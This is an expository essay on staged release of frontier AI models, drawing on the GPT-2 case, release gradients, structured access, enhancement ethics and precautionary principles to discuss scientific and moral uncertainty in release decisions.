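# Staged release of frontier AI models under scientific and moral uncertainty

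## Staged release and the two kinds of uncertainty

Staged release means giving an AI model to successively larger or less vetted groups, and deciding before each step whether to proceed. Developers use it mainly for frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The best-known early case is OpenAI's 2019 release of its language model GPT-2 in four stages over nine months.

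A developer in that position faces scientific uncertainty about what effects the release will have and how likely each one is. It may also face moral uncertainty about which standards to judge those effects by and how to weigh those standards against each other. A trial with a few thousand users can substantially reduce scientific uncertainty without reducing moral uncertainty, so whoever plans the stages has to know which kind each stage addresses.

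### What a release decision settles

A developer releasing a model decides who may use it, through what interface, with which safeguards (measures that block, reroute or monitor dangerous use), and whether to keep the ability to withdraw access. Public debate tends to focus on whether AI should be open or closed, which covers only part of this decision.

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ranks release options on a scale of six levels. The first is the fully closed model, which only the developer's staff can use and which outsiders may not know exists. The second is gradual or staged release. The remaining levels are hosted access through a website or app; access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software call the model while the developer logs and limits the traffic; downloadable models; and fully open models, which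 are released with their training data and code. The more open a model is, the better outsiders can study it and the less the developer can control its use. Staged release differs from the other levels because it is a way of moving along the scale and has no fixed place on it. Solaiman also treats gated or public access as a separate choice, since a developer can offer the same hosted model to twenty approved laboratories or to the public.

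Four levels of access cover most cases for frontier models: internal use; vetted access, for organisations or people the developer or a government has approved; general access, for ordinary customers and usually with safeguards; and open weights, where anyone can download the numerical parameters the model learned in training.

The last step, releasing the weights, matters most because no one can reverse it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), which argues that openness should depend on demonstrated safety, says that open weights come with "no undo button". A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) notes that after release the host can still monitor use, limit its rate, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, revoke access and shut the model down. Once somebody downloads the weights, the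 developer can do none of this for that copy. The new holder can also train the safeguards away. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Releasing the weights also has real benefits, including private use on one's own machines, independent auditing and less dependence on a few companies.

A developer that hosts a model keeps control of it only while the weights stay secret. In 2022 Stability AI tried to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, first as a hosted model and later as a download. The weights leaked after 12 days.

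*Structured Access* (Shevlane 2022) gives the fullest account of what a host can do. A model is both a file that people can copy and inspect and a tool that they can use without having the file. Structured access means letting people use the tool while the host keeps the file. It requires use controls, which govern who may use the model and for what. To prevent people from diagnosing patients with its model, a developer could remove medical text from the training data, or it could simply refuse access to users who plan to diagnose. Structured access also requires controls on modification and reproduction, so that users cannot alter the model or build a copy that lacks the use controls.

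Shevlane argues that releasing only part of a model works badly because no amount of how-to information enables only the good uses. For example, Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users couldn't get any replies from it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model.

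An obvious objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in developers. Shevlane answers that governments or independent bodies could set the access rules, and that open release lets people use the technology but gives them no say over how others use it. That answer depends on the quality of the outside body, and most places don't yet have one for open weights. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for when to publish them.

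Availability is also a poor measure of reach, because an open model that is expensive to run can have fewer users than a closed one. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight high-end AI chips, about $200,000 of hardware, while anyone can use a free chat interface without buying such hardware.

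### GPT-2, released in four sizes

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word. Given an opening, GPT-2 could often continue it for several coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) said that the company would hold back the full model for fear of fake news, impersonation, automated abuse and spam. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It released a small version immediately and three larger ones later.

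| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of its text, out of 10 | Published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 | First version of a report, a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 | A stronger detector, the final report |

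The credibility scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University, one of four institutions that studied GPT-2 in partnership with OpenAI. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism trained versions of the model on extremist writing, the University of Oregon examined it for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could detect its output.

In May OpenAI said the intervals between releases gave people time to assess each model, argue about its implications and look at its effects before the next one came. It had weighed how easily each size produced coherent text, how much human help that took, how soon others would replicate the work, what uses had appeared, how strong the demand was for good ones, and what experts thought. It gave no threshold for any of these factors. In August OpenAI still planned to publish the largest model within a few months.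 It said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million version could change the plan, but not how bad the findings would have to be. An expansion condition, which states what a developer must show before a model moves to the next stage, should be more specific than this.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's final report, found little reason to stop the release. The team had monitored online forums and seen some discussion of misuse, mostly among people with a poor understanding of the technology, and this discussion had declined by mid-May. They saw no misuse under way. They conceded that such monitoring provides little information about states and other well-resourced groups, which do not plan on public forums.

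Other findings were more worrying. Middlebury's versions of GPT-2 wrote consistent propaganda for four ideologies. The new detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, but OpenAI had said in August that a detector would likely need to reach at least 99.9% in real use. If a 95% detector were wrong equally often about human text, it would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million human-written posts. The Cornell survey helped persuade OpenAI to publish the largest model, because credibility had risen by 0.65 points between the two middle sizes but by only 0.19 between the second largest and the largest.

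Withholding the full GPT-2 model mattered less by November than it had in February. More than five groups had told OpenAI by August that they had replicated GPT-2, and others had released larger models by November. OpenAI kept to its schedule partly to give the field a complete test case. But nobody can tell from this case whether the delay helped, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the full model had come out in February. The lack of visible misuse fits equally well with the view that the delay gave people time to prepare and the view that the model was never very dangerous.

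Critics had said much of this at the start. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, estimated that replication would cost about $50,000 in rented computing, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. A foreign power planning to disrupt an election could easily afford that, but a small organisation trying to defend against it could not. Howard still valued a couple of months' warning, and ended undecided. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected more to the procedure. OpenAI had shown the full model to journalists before academics and had published a list of dangers without rigorously assessing them. It had also borrowed the phrase "responsible disclosure" from computer security, where a vendor can fix the flaw and everyone expects eventual publication. GPT-2 had no vendor who could fix it, and in February OpenAI had not set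 a date for publishing the full model.

In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, the Stanford researcher Hugh Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. He argued that restricting access is the only protection against destructive technologies, but that deceptive ones lose most of their power once the public knows about them. He wanted OpenAI to commit to a release date. The Gradient also published the opposite case, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which pointed out that fake media had never been so easy to make. Zhang's distinction is useful for GPT-2 but does not carry over to a model that can find flaws in software, because public knowledge of such a model does not fix the flaws.

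In 2019 OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 by model size, making each size available to the whole public at once, and people could keep their copies. For this reason Shevlane classes GPT-2 as selective disclosure, and its successor GPT-3, which approved users reached through an API, as an early example of structured access. OpenAI sorted uses of GPT-3 into permitted, forbidden and case-by-case, and could cut off anyone who broke the rules. Developers now more often stage release by user, hosting one model and gradually giving more people access to it.

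Companies also test more before release, but the outside evaluators they increasingly rely on often get limited access and little time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien, 2026). Early users may now have urgent work to do. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser before the model's public release.

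### Not knowing what a release will do

Andy Stirling, who studies how governments use scientific advice, argued in *Nature* in 2010 that experts too often treat everything they do not know as a measurable risk. Properly speaking, risk means that we can list the possible outcomes and assign them probabilities, as with airline accidents. Uncertainty, in the economist Frank Knight's strict sense, means that we can name an outcome but have no sound basis for giving it a probability. Under ignorance, we cannot even name the outcome. Chemists once thought halogenated hydrocarbons were inert, for example, and nobody assessed the risk to the ozone layer because nobody had thought of it.

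A release involves risk, uncertainty and ignorance. A safeguard's refusal of harmless questions is a risk because the developer can count how often it happens. Whether a government would use GPT-2 in a disinformation campaign was uncertain in Knight's sense. OpenAI acknowledged its ignorance in the announcement by including "other applications we can't yet anticipate" in its list of feared uses.

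A wider group of users helps with each of these, though unevenly. It yields counts, sometimes gives a basis for a probability where there was none, and reveals surprises, but only those that this group can produce. Stirling's reminder that absence of evidence of harm differs from evidence of absence applies directly to OpenAI's monitoring of forums. He also gives a reason to distrust a single confident figure. The results of 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies differed by several orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies, yet many of the studies reported little or no uncertainty.

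### Not knowing how to judge it

People who knew every effect of releasing a model would still disagree about whether to release it. Moral philosophers show this with cases that stipulate every fact. In the trolley problem, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, turning the trolley will certainly kill one person and leaving it will certainly kill five, yet people still dispute what to do. *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill 2019) therefore separates empirical uncertainty from fundamental moral uncertainty. Moral uncertainty is doubt in one decision-maker's mind, so it differs from disagreement among people. But finding that thoughtful people disagree is a common reason for a developer to become less sure.

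Suppose a developer of AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance, does not know whether a more engaging model will make users rely on their companions. It runs a trial in which half of ten thousand volunteers use the model for a year. The results clearly show that users feel less lonely and spend three hours a week less with friends, and that most of them, told all this, want to keep the companion. The scientific question now has a good answer, but even a trial of a hundred thousand people would not settle how to judge the result. Someone who judges by how people feel will count it as a benefit. Someone who thinks that friendship between persons has a value of its own will see a loss that the users do not notice. A third person will say that adults may choose whose company they keep.

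Data can still change some moral judgments. A critic who objected only because users would come to regret their reliance should drop the objection if they do not. The developer also had to apply a standard in deciding what to measure, before any results came in. If the trial had recorded only loneliness, the lost hours with friends would not have been part of the argument. Stirling calls experts' disagreement over how to frame options, benefits and harms "ambiguity", and it lies on the border between scientific and moral uncertainty.

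The effects of a release can be known or unknown, and the standards for judging them can be settled or unsettled, which gives four situations. When the effects are known and the standards are settled, there is little to deliberate about. For example, if a hosted model sometimes shows one customer's conversations to another, the developer fixes the problem before releasing the model. GPT-2 had unknown effects under a settled standard, a situation in which evidence is worth gathering. Hardly anybody in that debate wanted automated disinformation, and the disagreement was about whether the model would cause it and whether withholding the model would help.

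Sexual fiction is a case of known effects and unsettled standards. A developer can predict quite well that its model will write it on request, but, as Solaiman notes, what counts as appropriate output depends on religion, culture and personal belief, and further testing will not settle whose view should govern. At first, both the companion's effects and the standards for judging it were uncertain. The trial resolved only the uncertainty about effects, which is progress, though perhaps less than the developer hoped for.

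In any of these situations the developer has, broadly, three options: release to everyone now, release to vetted users first, or hold. Landolt and colleagues compare the same three for models that can attack and defend software, and note that developers' existing safety frameworks determine whether to deploy a model but not how. Releasing to everyone brings the benefits soonest and produces the most evidence about the model's effects, but that evidence arrives after the public has borne those effects. Vetted access produces evidence from people who may behave very differently from the public. Holding is not neutral, because people who would have gained from the model go without it, the developer's own staff may go on using it, and other groups may build the same thing, as OpenAI found within six months.

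## Arguments from the ethics of human enhancement

Human enhancement means using drugs, genetic modification, implants or other technology to improve the capacities of healthy people. Philosophers writing about it met both scientific and moral uncertainty early. A pill that made people much more intelligent might have effects that trials had missed, and it might also change how those people judged the effects. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) describe a "double epistemic predicament", in which people can neither predict the consequences of enhancement well nor be sure how to evaluate them. They add that this predicament is ordinary, since nobody can calculate the odds that a marriage or a major social reform will turn out well.

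Holub (2018), in *Human Enhancement Ethics and Uncertainty*, separates scientific from philosophical uncertainty. Biologists keep revising what they know about cells and ageing, and some advocates of enhancement make predictions far beyond current science. The philosopher John Harris writes of people living to 150 or even 1,000, while laboratories can grow only some tissues and simple organs such as a windpipe. Better biology will narrow that gap, but it will not help parents who are told to aim for a child with the best possible life, because nobody has settled what the best life is.

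Holub also notes that people can be sure of the goal but unsure of the means. Raising someone's IQ from 89 to 115 is a familiar goal because many people already have an IQ of 115, but nobody knows how safe the procedure would be. Making someone more intelligent than any human has ever been is an unfamiliar goal, and the safety of the procedure is also unknown. Holub thinks it is rational to oppose such radical enhancement, and would forbid any procedure that raises serious doubts at the outset. Applied to AI, this reasoning supports testing a model that answers tax questions more accurately than the last one, and delaying an AI companion that is meant to be better company than any friend.

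Nicholas Agar, a leading critic of radical enhancement, imagines enhancement without end, in which each adulthood turns out to be the childhood of something more advanced. He objects that people on their way to a posthuman adulthood would have no one who had already reached it to guide them, as parents and teachers guide children. Holub quotes Agar's complaint that "we lack radically enhanced guardians".

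A developer with a new model has no experienced guardian either, but waiting will not produce one, because people gain experience of a model only when someone uses it. If three accountancy firms use the model for a year, they can advise firms that adopt it later. Agar's point therefore supports release in small steps more than an indefinite hold. The three firms' advice will not cover what happens once every firm uses the model and the tax office has changed its forms in response, because none of them has experienced that.

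### Agar's moral risk asymmetry

In some moral choices, one option looks much less risky than the other, even to people who cannot put numbers on their doubts. For example, a diner may be fairly confident that eating meat is permissible but admit that it may be a grave wrong. Ordering the vegetable curry means giving up a little pleasure if meat is permissible, while ordering the steak is terrible if it is not. The diner seems to have a good reason to order the curry, even without a formal rule for weighing moral theories against each other.

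Agar's case against radical enhancement, in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), has a similar shape. He accepts moderate enhancement, which keeps people within or close to the range that humans already reach, and objects to going far beyond it. His objection relies on a distinction between external and internal goods that he takes from Alasdair MacIntyre. A chess player can win prize money, which is external to the game, and can also have the flash of insight that reveals a brilliant move, which exists only in playing. A calculator gives its user the right answer and takes away the understanding that comes from working it out. In steps, the argument is:

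1. People can pursue radical enhancement or refrain from it.
2. Present human capacities make possible internal goods, in work, sport, art and relationships, that nothing can replace.
3. The external goods that attract people to enhancement, such as cures and wiser policies, can also come from tools outside the body.
4. Nobody knows which of two moral worlds is the real one. In one of them, enhanced life offers no new internal goods to make up for the old ones. In the other it does, and they may be better.
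5. If there are no new internal goods, enhancement brings a serious loss for little gain. If there are, enhancement still destroys goods that people value now, in exchange for goods that only enhanced people could appreciate.
6. People who refrain keep their existing internal goods in either world, and tools supply the external ones.
7. So people should refrain, unless the chance that enhancement brings no new internal goods is negligible.

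Agar supports step 3 with a story about a pharaoh who wants a pyramid built faster. The pharaoh could give the workers strength drugs and robotic limbs, or buy machines that cut and haul the stone. Agar thinks anybody would buy the machines, because putting technology into bodies is risky and the machines do the job without it.

But a machine that hauls stone also replaces the person who hauled it. The pharaoh's labourers may not regret losing that work, but a surgeon or translator replaced by a machine loses not only an income but also the practice of a craft, which is the kind of internal good Agar wants to protect. Enhancement might even preserve that good, if an enhanced surgeon could keep up with the machine. So step 6 is false, or at least much too optimistic.

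Refraining may also be morally risky. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that people may be too short-sighted and partial to cope with climate change and weapons of mass destruction without moral enhancement. If they might be right, both options carry grave moral risks, and uncertainty about one of them cannot settle the choice. Step 5 also has a weakness, because it discounts the new goods on the grounds that people cannot appreciate them yet. Children cannot yet appreciate the goods of adult life either, but Bostrom and Ord point out that nobody thinks it bad for them to grow up.

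In the debate about AI release, AI corresponds to the machine that hauls the stone. Taken alone, Agar's argument would favour releasing AI systems as an alternative to enhancing people. The objection to step 6 removes that support, and it applies equally to developers who assume that withholding a model is morally safe. Suppose a model reads X-rays better than radiologists do. If the developer withholds it, radiologists keep their skill, but some patients die of tumours that the model would have caught. How much the radiologists' skill should count against those deaths is a moral question with no obvious default answer. The asymmetry supports delay only where almost nothing is lost by withholding the model, as might be true of a voice-cloning feature that few honest customers want. In other cases, it supports neither delay nor release.

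Talk of moral worlds can also make a vague fear look rigorous. The philosopher Hans Jonas advised people in doubt to listen to the worst prognosis because they cannot predict technology well. *Not Too Risky. How to Take a Reasonable Stance on Human Enhancement* criticises this advice on the grounds that poor predictive ability makes the bad prognosis as unreliable as the good one. The article breaks a risk down into something people value, a threat to it, and a vulnerability to that threat. Rueda (2023), in *The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics*, discusses a related fault, in which people begin with "if this became possible" and soon treat the possibility as a fact that demands action.

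A developer who fears that a model "might destabilise society" has not yet identified a risk in this sense. The fear that the model could let a novice shut down a water company whose controllers run outdated software has all three parts and is testable.

### The reversal tests

Bostrom and Ord suspected that much of the opposition to enhancement came from status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for an option because it is the existing one. Their evidence includes a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. The survey offered everyone six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with the reliable supply, 60.2% preferred what they had and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with the unreliable supply, 58.3% preferred what they had and 5.8% chose the reliable service. It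 is very unlikely that each group already had the service that suited it, so the results suggest status quo bias.

Their reversal test applies to people who think that raising some quantity would have bad consequences overall. If these people think that lowering it would also be bad, they are committed to saying that the present value is a local optimum, where a small change in either direction makes things worse. Most points on a curve are not local optima, so they owe an explanation of why the present value is one. For example, people who oppose both raising and lowering human intelligence have to explain why the present level is about right.

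Bostrom and Ord consider several possible reasons for leaving a human trait as it is. Evolution may already have optimised the trait, which is plausible for the ratio of heart size to body size but much less so for intelligence, because modern life rewards abstract reasoning more than life on the savannah did. The transition may be too burdensome, as adopting the metric system might be for the United States, though a one-off burden has to be very large to outweigh a permanent gain. The change may also be risky, but risk favours the status quo only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains, and people find losses easier to imagine. For example, a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are could hardly have foreseen literature or music.

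The fourth explanation is that people may have moral reasons only to benefit those who exist or will exist anyway, not to create new people with better lives. Bostrom and Ord reply that existing people have their own reasons to want more intelligence. Nobody would eat lead paint to become slightly less intelligent, and older people would benefit from a more capable younger generation.

Bostrom and Ord's reversal test does not favor every proposed enhancement. Making everyone four inches taller, for example, would bring no obvious benefit and would mean altering clothes, buildings and vehicles. Some critics of enhancement can also answer the test consistently. Michael Sandel objects to genetic enhancement because it gives parents too much control over their children, and he seems to think that parents already have too much. The test is weaker for very large changes, because a wide range of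 values for a trait is more likely to contain the optimum than a narrow one. It also covers only consequences, and leaves open whether some changes would violate people's rights. Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord missed a way to meet the burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they believe.

The double reversal test deals with transition costs and risk more directly. In the thought experiment, a poison gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to offset the damage, and most people would want to use it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, so everyone will become more intelligent than they were before the accident. If it would be absurd to put poison back in the water to prevent this, there is a strong initial case that the therapy would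 have been good even without the poison.

The simple test fits the common decision of how many organisations may use a hosted model fairly well, because the developer can raise or lower that number. Suppose forty law firms use a new model, and the developer thinks that admitting ten more would be a mistake. The developer should then ask whether thirty would be better than forty and, if not, why forty is right. There might be a good reason, such as that the staff who review suspicious use can keep up with only forty firms, in which case the developer should consider hiring more staff. If nobody can give a reason, forty may be an arbitrary number chosen for the launch announcement.

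Suppose a fault locks out ten of the forty firms for a year, and the developer admits ten others to keep the number up. Once engineers repair the fault, the developer must either expel the newcomers or accept fifty firms. If it would rather accept fifty, it needs to explain why it refused fifty at the start. It might reply that it has learned from the newcomers' year of using the model without trouble. Bostrom and Ord avoid this complication by stipulating that their therapy is safe. A developer keeps learning from month to month, so it should ask what it would have done if the year had taught it nothing.

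The reversal tests are much less helpful for bigger decisions. Going from forty firms to the general public is a very large change, and publishing the weights is irreversible. The tests support the next small step, since they require a developer that has stopped to explain why it stopped there.

### The wisdom of nature

Many people feel that it is reckless to tamper with anything as intricate as the human body. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) think there is some truth in this. Doctors often fail even to repair the body, and the paper cites estimates that medical treatment itself causes 2% to 4% of deaths in the United States. Bostrom and Sandberg turn the feeling into a question they call the evolutionary optimality challenge: if a trait would be such an improvement, why have humans not evolved it already? They accept three kinds of answer.

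Evolution may not have given us a trait that would benefit us now because the trade-offs have changed. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its energy. Our ancestors often lacked the food to sustain a more active brain, but people with plenty of food could sustain one. This would explain why evolution has not already produced the effect of a drug that gave people more mental energy and made them burn more calories. A drug that let people sleep less would be harder to justify this way, because sleep does more than save energy and scientists do not fully understand its other functions.

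Another answer is that evolution favours traits that leave more descendants, and these are not always the traits people value. Bostrom and Sandberg call this value discordance. Greater compassion might have been a handicap to an ancestor who spared enemies, but that is no reason to reject a drug that increases compassion today. Whoever proposes such a drug still has to work out why the trait was a handicap. If a drug improves people's mathematics and nobody can think of how being better at mathematics would have left our ancestors with fewer descendants, the drug may have an important effect that nobody has noticed.

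The remaining answer is that evolution could not have produced the trait, or has not had time to. For example, no animal can grow a titanium skeleton. Surgeons can remove the human appendix, which easily becomes infected, but natural selection cannot shrink it away gradually because a smaller appendix is at greater risk of infection.

When nobody can explain why humans lack a trait, Bostrom and Sandberg advise great caution about interventions to produce it, unless there is other evidence, such as long experience with a drug or tests in animals. When the best explanation is that the trait would do more harm than good, they expect the intervention to fail or backfire. When plausible explanations conflict, they would gamble if the odds were good enough, and otherwise gather evidence or try something else. They intend this approach to complement clinical trials, which can miss subtle or delayed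 side effects. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), a later restatement, starts from the same observation that interventions in complex evolved systems often fail when people understand the systems poorly.

Allen Buchanan, who defends enhancement against its blanket opponents, also wants cautionary rules but bases them on something else. *Breaking evolution's chains* (2011), which he wrote with Russell Powell, objects that a trait's evolutionary history is indirect and possibly misleading evidence about the effects of changing it. The article proposes criteria based on cause and effect in the individual organism's development. Roughly, one should ask what else depends on the part to be changed, and worry less about how the part came to be there. In a later chapter, *Breaking Evolution's Chains*, Powell and Buchanan (2014) still grant a kernel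 of truth in appeals to the wisdom of nature, and argue that genetic modification needs cautionary rules.

Buchanan's book *Beyond Humanity?* lists rules for reducing the risk of unintended harm. Spiekermann (2011), in a review with the same title, thinks the book's optimism overshadows them. The human immune system is far from perfect, but it has brought the species through every epidemic so far, which is some evidence that it will cope with the next one. No new biomedical intervention has a comparable record.

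An AI model's weights come from a recent period of training, so a developer who changes them doesn't disturb an evolved design. But the institutions that will encounter the model do have a history, and a version of the challenge applies to them. Suppose a city council lets residents file unlimited objections to a building plan and answers every one. It has never needed a limit because writing an objection takes an evening, so few people write more than one. A model that can write a hundred in a minute removes the effort that kept the system workable, even though the council's rules never mentioned it.

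For each major use, a developer can ask what has kept people from doing it and what will happen when the model removes that obstacle. The answer may favour release. If nobody has checked a hospital's old records for dosage errors because the work is slow and dull, a model that does it quickly is probably an improvement. Councils are also younger and less tested than immune systems, so a practice's survival is weaker evidence of its value.

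The evolutionary challenge supports delay if the model would disrupt an existing practice that nobody can explain, and a trial if somebody can explain the practice. Buchanan's approach supports small steps, starting where little else depends on the result. The council might let the model summarise objections long before letting it rule on them.

### Choices that change the chooser

L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and change the standards by which they judge the experience. Having a child may be like this. People facing such a choice cannot just consult their preferences, because they first have to decide whether their present or later preferences should count. Agar uses a similar point against radical enhancement. Someone might choose it for bad reasons and be delighted afterwards because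 their values have changed. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, notes that this can happen to a whole country, whose citizens may come to welcome the results of a policy they would have rejected if they had known what it would do.

Blackford doesn't think this should stop people. They make transformative choices all the time, when they become parents or soldiers or train as doctors, and they manage because they have watched others do it and because their present values include some openness to change. Blackford also doesn't think people should rule out a change just because it conflicts with their present values. If earlier generations had foreseen that many sexual taboos would weaken, they might have prevented it, and many people are now glad that they didn't. Radical enhancement is a harder case because it is "doubly unknown": it would change people's standards, and nobody has been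 through it yet. Blackford would therefore approach it by way of moderate enhancement, with "successive stocktakes, decision points, and iterations".

Most AI releases, such as a better spam filter, will not change their users' values, but AI companions might. In the imagined companion trial, most users wanted to keep their companions, but a year of use may have changed what they wanted from friendship. The developer could have asked all the volunteers beforehand what they would regard as a bad result, then asked both users and those without a companion again at the end. A large gap between the two groups' later answers would be a reason not to treat the users' satisfaction as decisive.

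Paul's problem supports small steps only if, at each stocktake, the developer considers both the standard people held at the start and the one they hold now. Otherwise a series of comfortable steps could lead users to something that nearly all of them would once have refused. They might be right to have changed their minds, but the developer should know that they did.

### When harm is easier than benefit

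Persson and Savulescu also argue that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them to the same degree. For example, almost anyone with a car could kill several people on a given day, but hardly anyone will have the chance to save as many. A technology that makes everyone more powerful can therefore make everyone less safe, even if nearly everyone means well. This is part of their case for improving people's morals as well as their tools, although, as Holub notes, they think it too early to say what an extensive programme of biological moral enhancement would look like. A developer cannot make its customers more moral, but it can choose which of them get access first.

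Suppose ten of a model's million users want to do serious harm. If each of the others gains something worth $100 a year, the total annual benefit is just under $100 million, and the ten would cancel it by causing about $10 million of damage each. That is absurd for a model that writes cover letters but easy to imagine for one that can find flaws in hospital software. Among a thousand users with the same proportion of malicious people, the expected number of malicious users is 0.01, and checking who the users are should reduce it further.

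Some benefits are larger and more widespread, though. A programmer who repairs a flaw in a browser protects everyone who installs the update, and the repair is easy to copy. Bostrom and Ord argue more broadly that anyone who counts the dangers of greater intelligence should also count the dangers it would help to reduce, such as pandemics. So Persson and Savulescu's argument supports giving vetted users access first when a model gives one person great destructive power and defenders need time to use the model, but it gives little reason to delay the release of other models.

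### Consent, withdrawal and rivals

An adult who takes an enhancing drug can accept its side effects. When a developer releases a model that imitates voices, its customers accept the terms of service, but a woman called by a scammer who uses the model to imitate her grandson has not agreed to any risk. People do not always consent to enhancement either, since an embryo cannot agree to genetic modification. Spiekermann describes a drug that improves thinking and works best when everybody takes it, so that people who refuse it for fear of the side effects are at a grave disadvantage. A translator who would prefer not to use AI may be in a similar position.

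Still, most people affected by a widely used model will never have agreed to the risks. This limits what a trial can justify, because volunteers can accept risks only for themselves. If the likely harm falls mainly on people who do not use the model, that is a reason to delay expansion even if customers are pleased, and the developer needs separate evidence about those people. The reversal tests miss this problem because they compare consequences regardless of who agreed to bear them.

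However, a developer that hosts a model can switch it off, whereas a genetic change that parents make to an embryo can pass to that child's descendants. Blackford's stocktakes are only useful if somebody can act on the result, so the case for small steps is stronger for hosted AI than for the technology Blackford had in mind. Switching off the model still does not undo what people did with it. The woman will not get her money back, and users who relied on a companion will lose it. Open-weight models are closer to the genetic case because copies can spread and be copied again, so Holub's and Agar's arguments for caution apply more strongly to them.

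Agar's argument also treats enhancement as something we can choose to have or not. A developer seldom has that choice, because others may build the same thing, as they did with GPT-2. If a rival will release a comparable model in three months, withholding a model only delays the capability by three months, and people then get it with the rival's safeguards, which may be worse. This weakens any argument for withholding a model for long.

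It is also convenient for a developer to believe that a rival will release a similar model anyway, and the rival can say the same about the developer. Estimating the delay is more useful than repeating that claim. Suppose there is an even chance that a rival will release a similar model in three months, and that otherwise nobody will do so for a year. A developer willing to hold its model for the whole year delays the public's access by seven and a half months on average. That delay may be well worth it if hospitals would use the time to repair their software, but probably not if patients would spend it waiting for a better diagnosis.

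## Choosing a precautionary rule when effects are unknown

A developer can weigh a delay against a danger only if it has some idea how likely the danger is, and often it has none. Environmental regulators have faced this problem for decades, and many rely on the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm even without proof that it will occur. The principle grew partly out of past mistakes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators often disregarded possible harms for lack of scientific proof. By the time scientists had established that asbestos causes lung disease, for example, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

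*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the precautionary principle to the danger that AI could destroy humanity, and argues that international law obliges states to regulate the technology. It also cites critics who think that precaution undermines progress in AI. The principle has many versions, so supporters and critics may have different ones in mind. A developer that waited long enough to choose a version could find one to defend almost any release decision.

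### Harm, knowledge and response

Most versions of the precautionary principle have three parts: a harm condition, which states what damage matters; a knowledge condition, which states how much evidence of that damage is needed; and a recommended precaution. Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* treats all three as adjustable. One of his examples would ban any activity that could conceivably do irreversible harm. A developer following this rule could never publish a model's weights, because some irreversible harm is always conceivable. Another example recommends a feasible substitute for an activity if there is some scientific evidence that it could do irreversible harm. Under that rule, the developer could publish the weights of a model that seemed harmless, but would offer hosted access instead if tests found evidence of such harm.

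The UN's 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. It says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This removes an excuse for doing nothing but doesn't require any particular action. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, written by a group of scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, is stronger. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. A developer under the weak version could not refuse to test its model on the grounds that nobody had proved it dangerous, while the strong version would also require it to produce evidence of safety before release.

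The knowledge condition is the hardest part of a precautionary rule to set. The Federal Ethics Committee on Non-Human Biotechnology (ECNH) advises the Swiss government. Its *Precaution in the environmental field* (2018) reserves precaution for two situations. In the first, people can judge the probability of damage only roughly, as with an avalanche. In the second, there are scientifically plausible signs of damage but people cannot judge its probability even roughly, as with long-term nuclear waste storage. If there is no sign of any particular damage, the committee thinks people have no duty to react because they cannot.

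Stirling and Gee take nearly the opposite view. According to *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017), they think precaution matters most when people cannot list the possible outcomes, as with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The committee is right that nobody can design a safeguard against a harm nobody has thought of. But a developer can prepare for surprises in general by hosting the model and keeping the ability to withdraw it, so ignorance does bear on how to release it.

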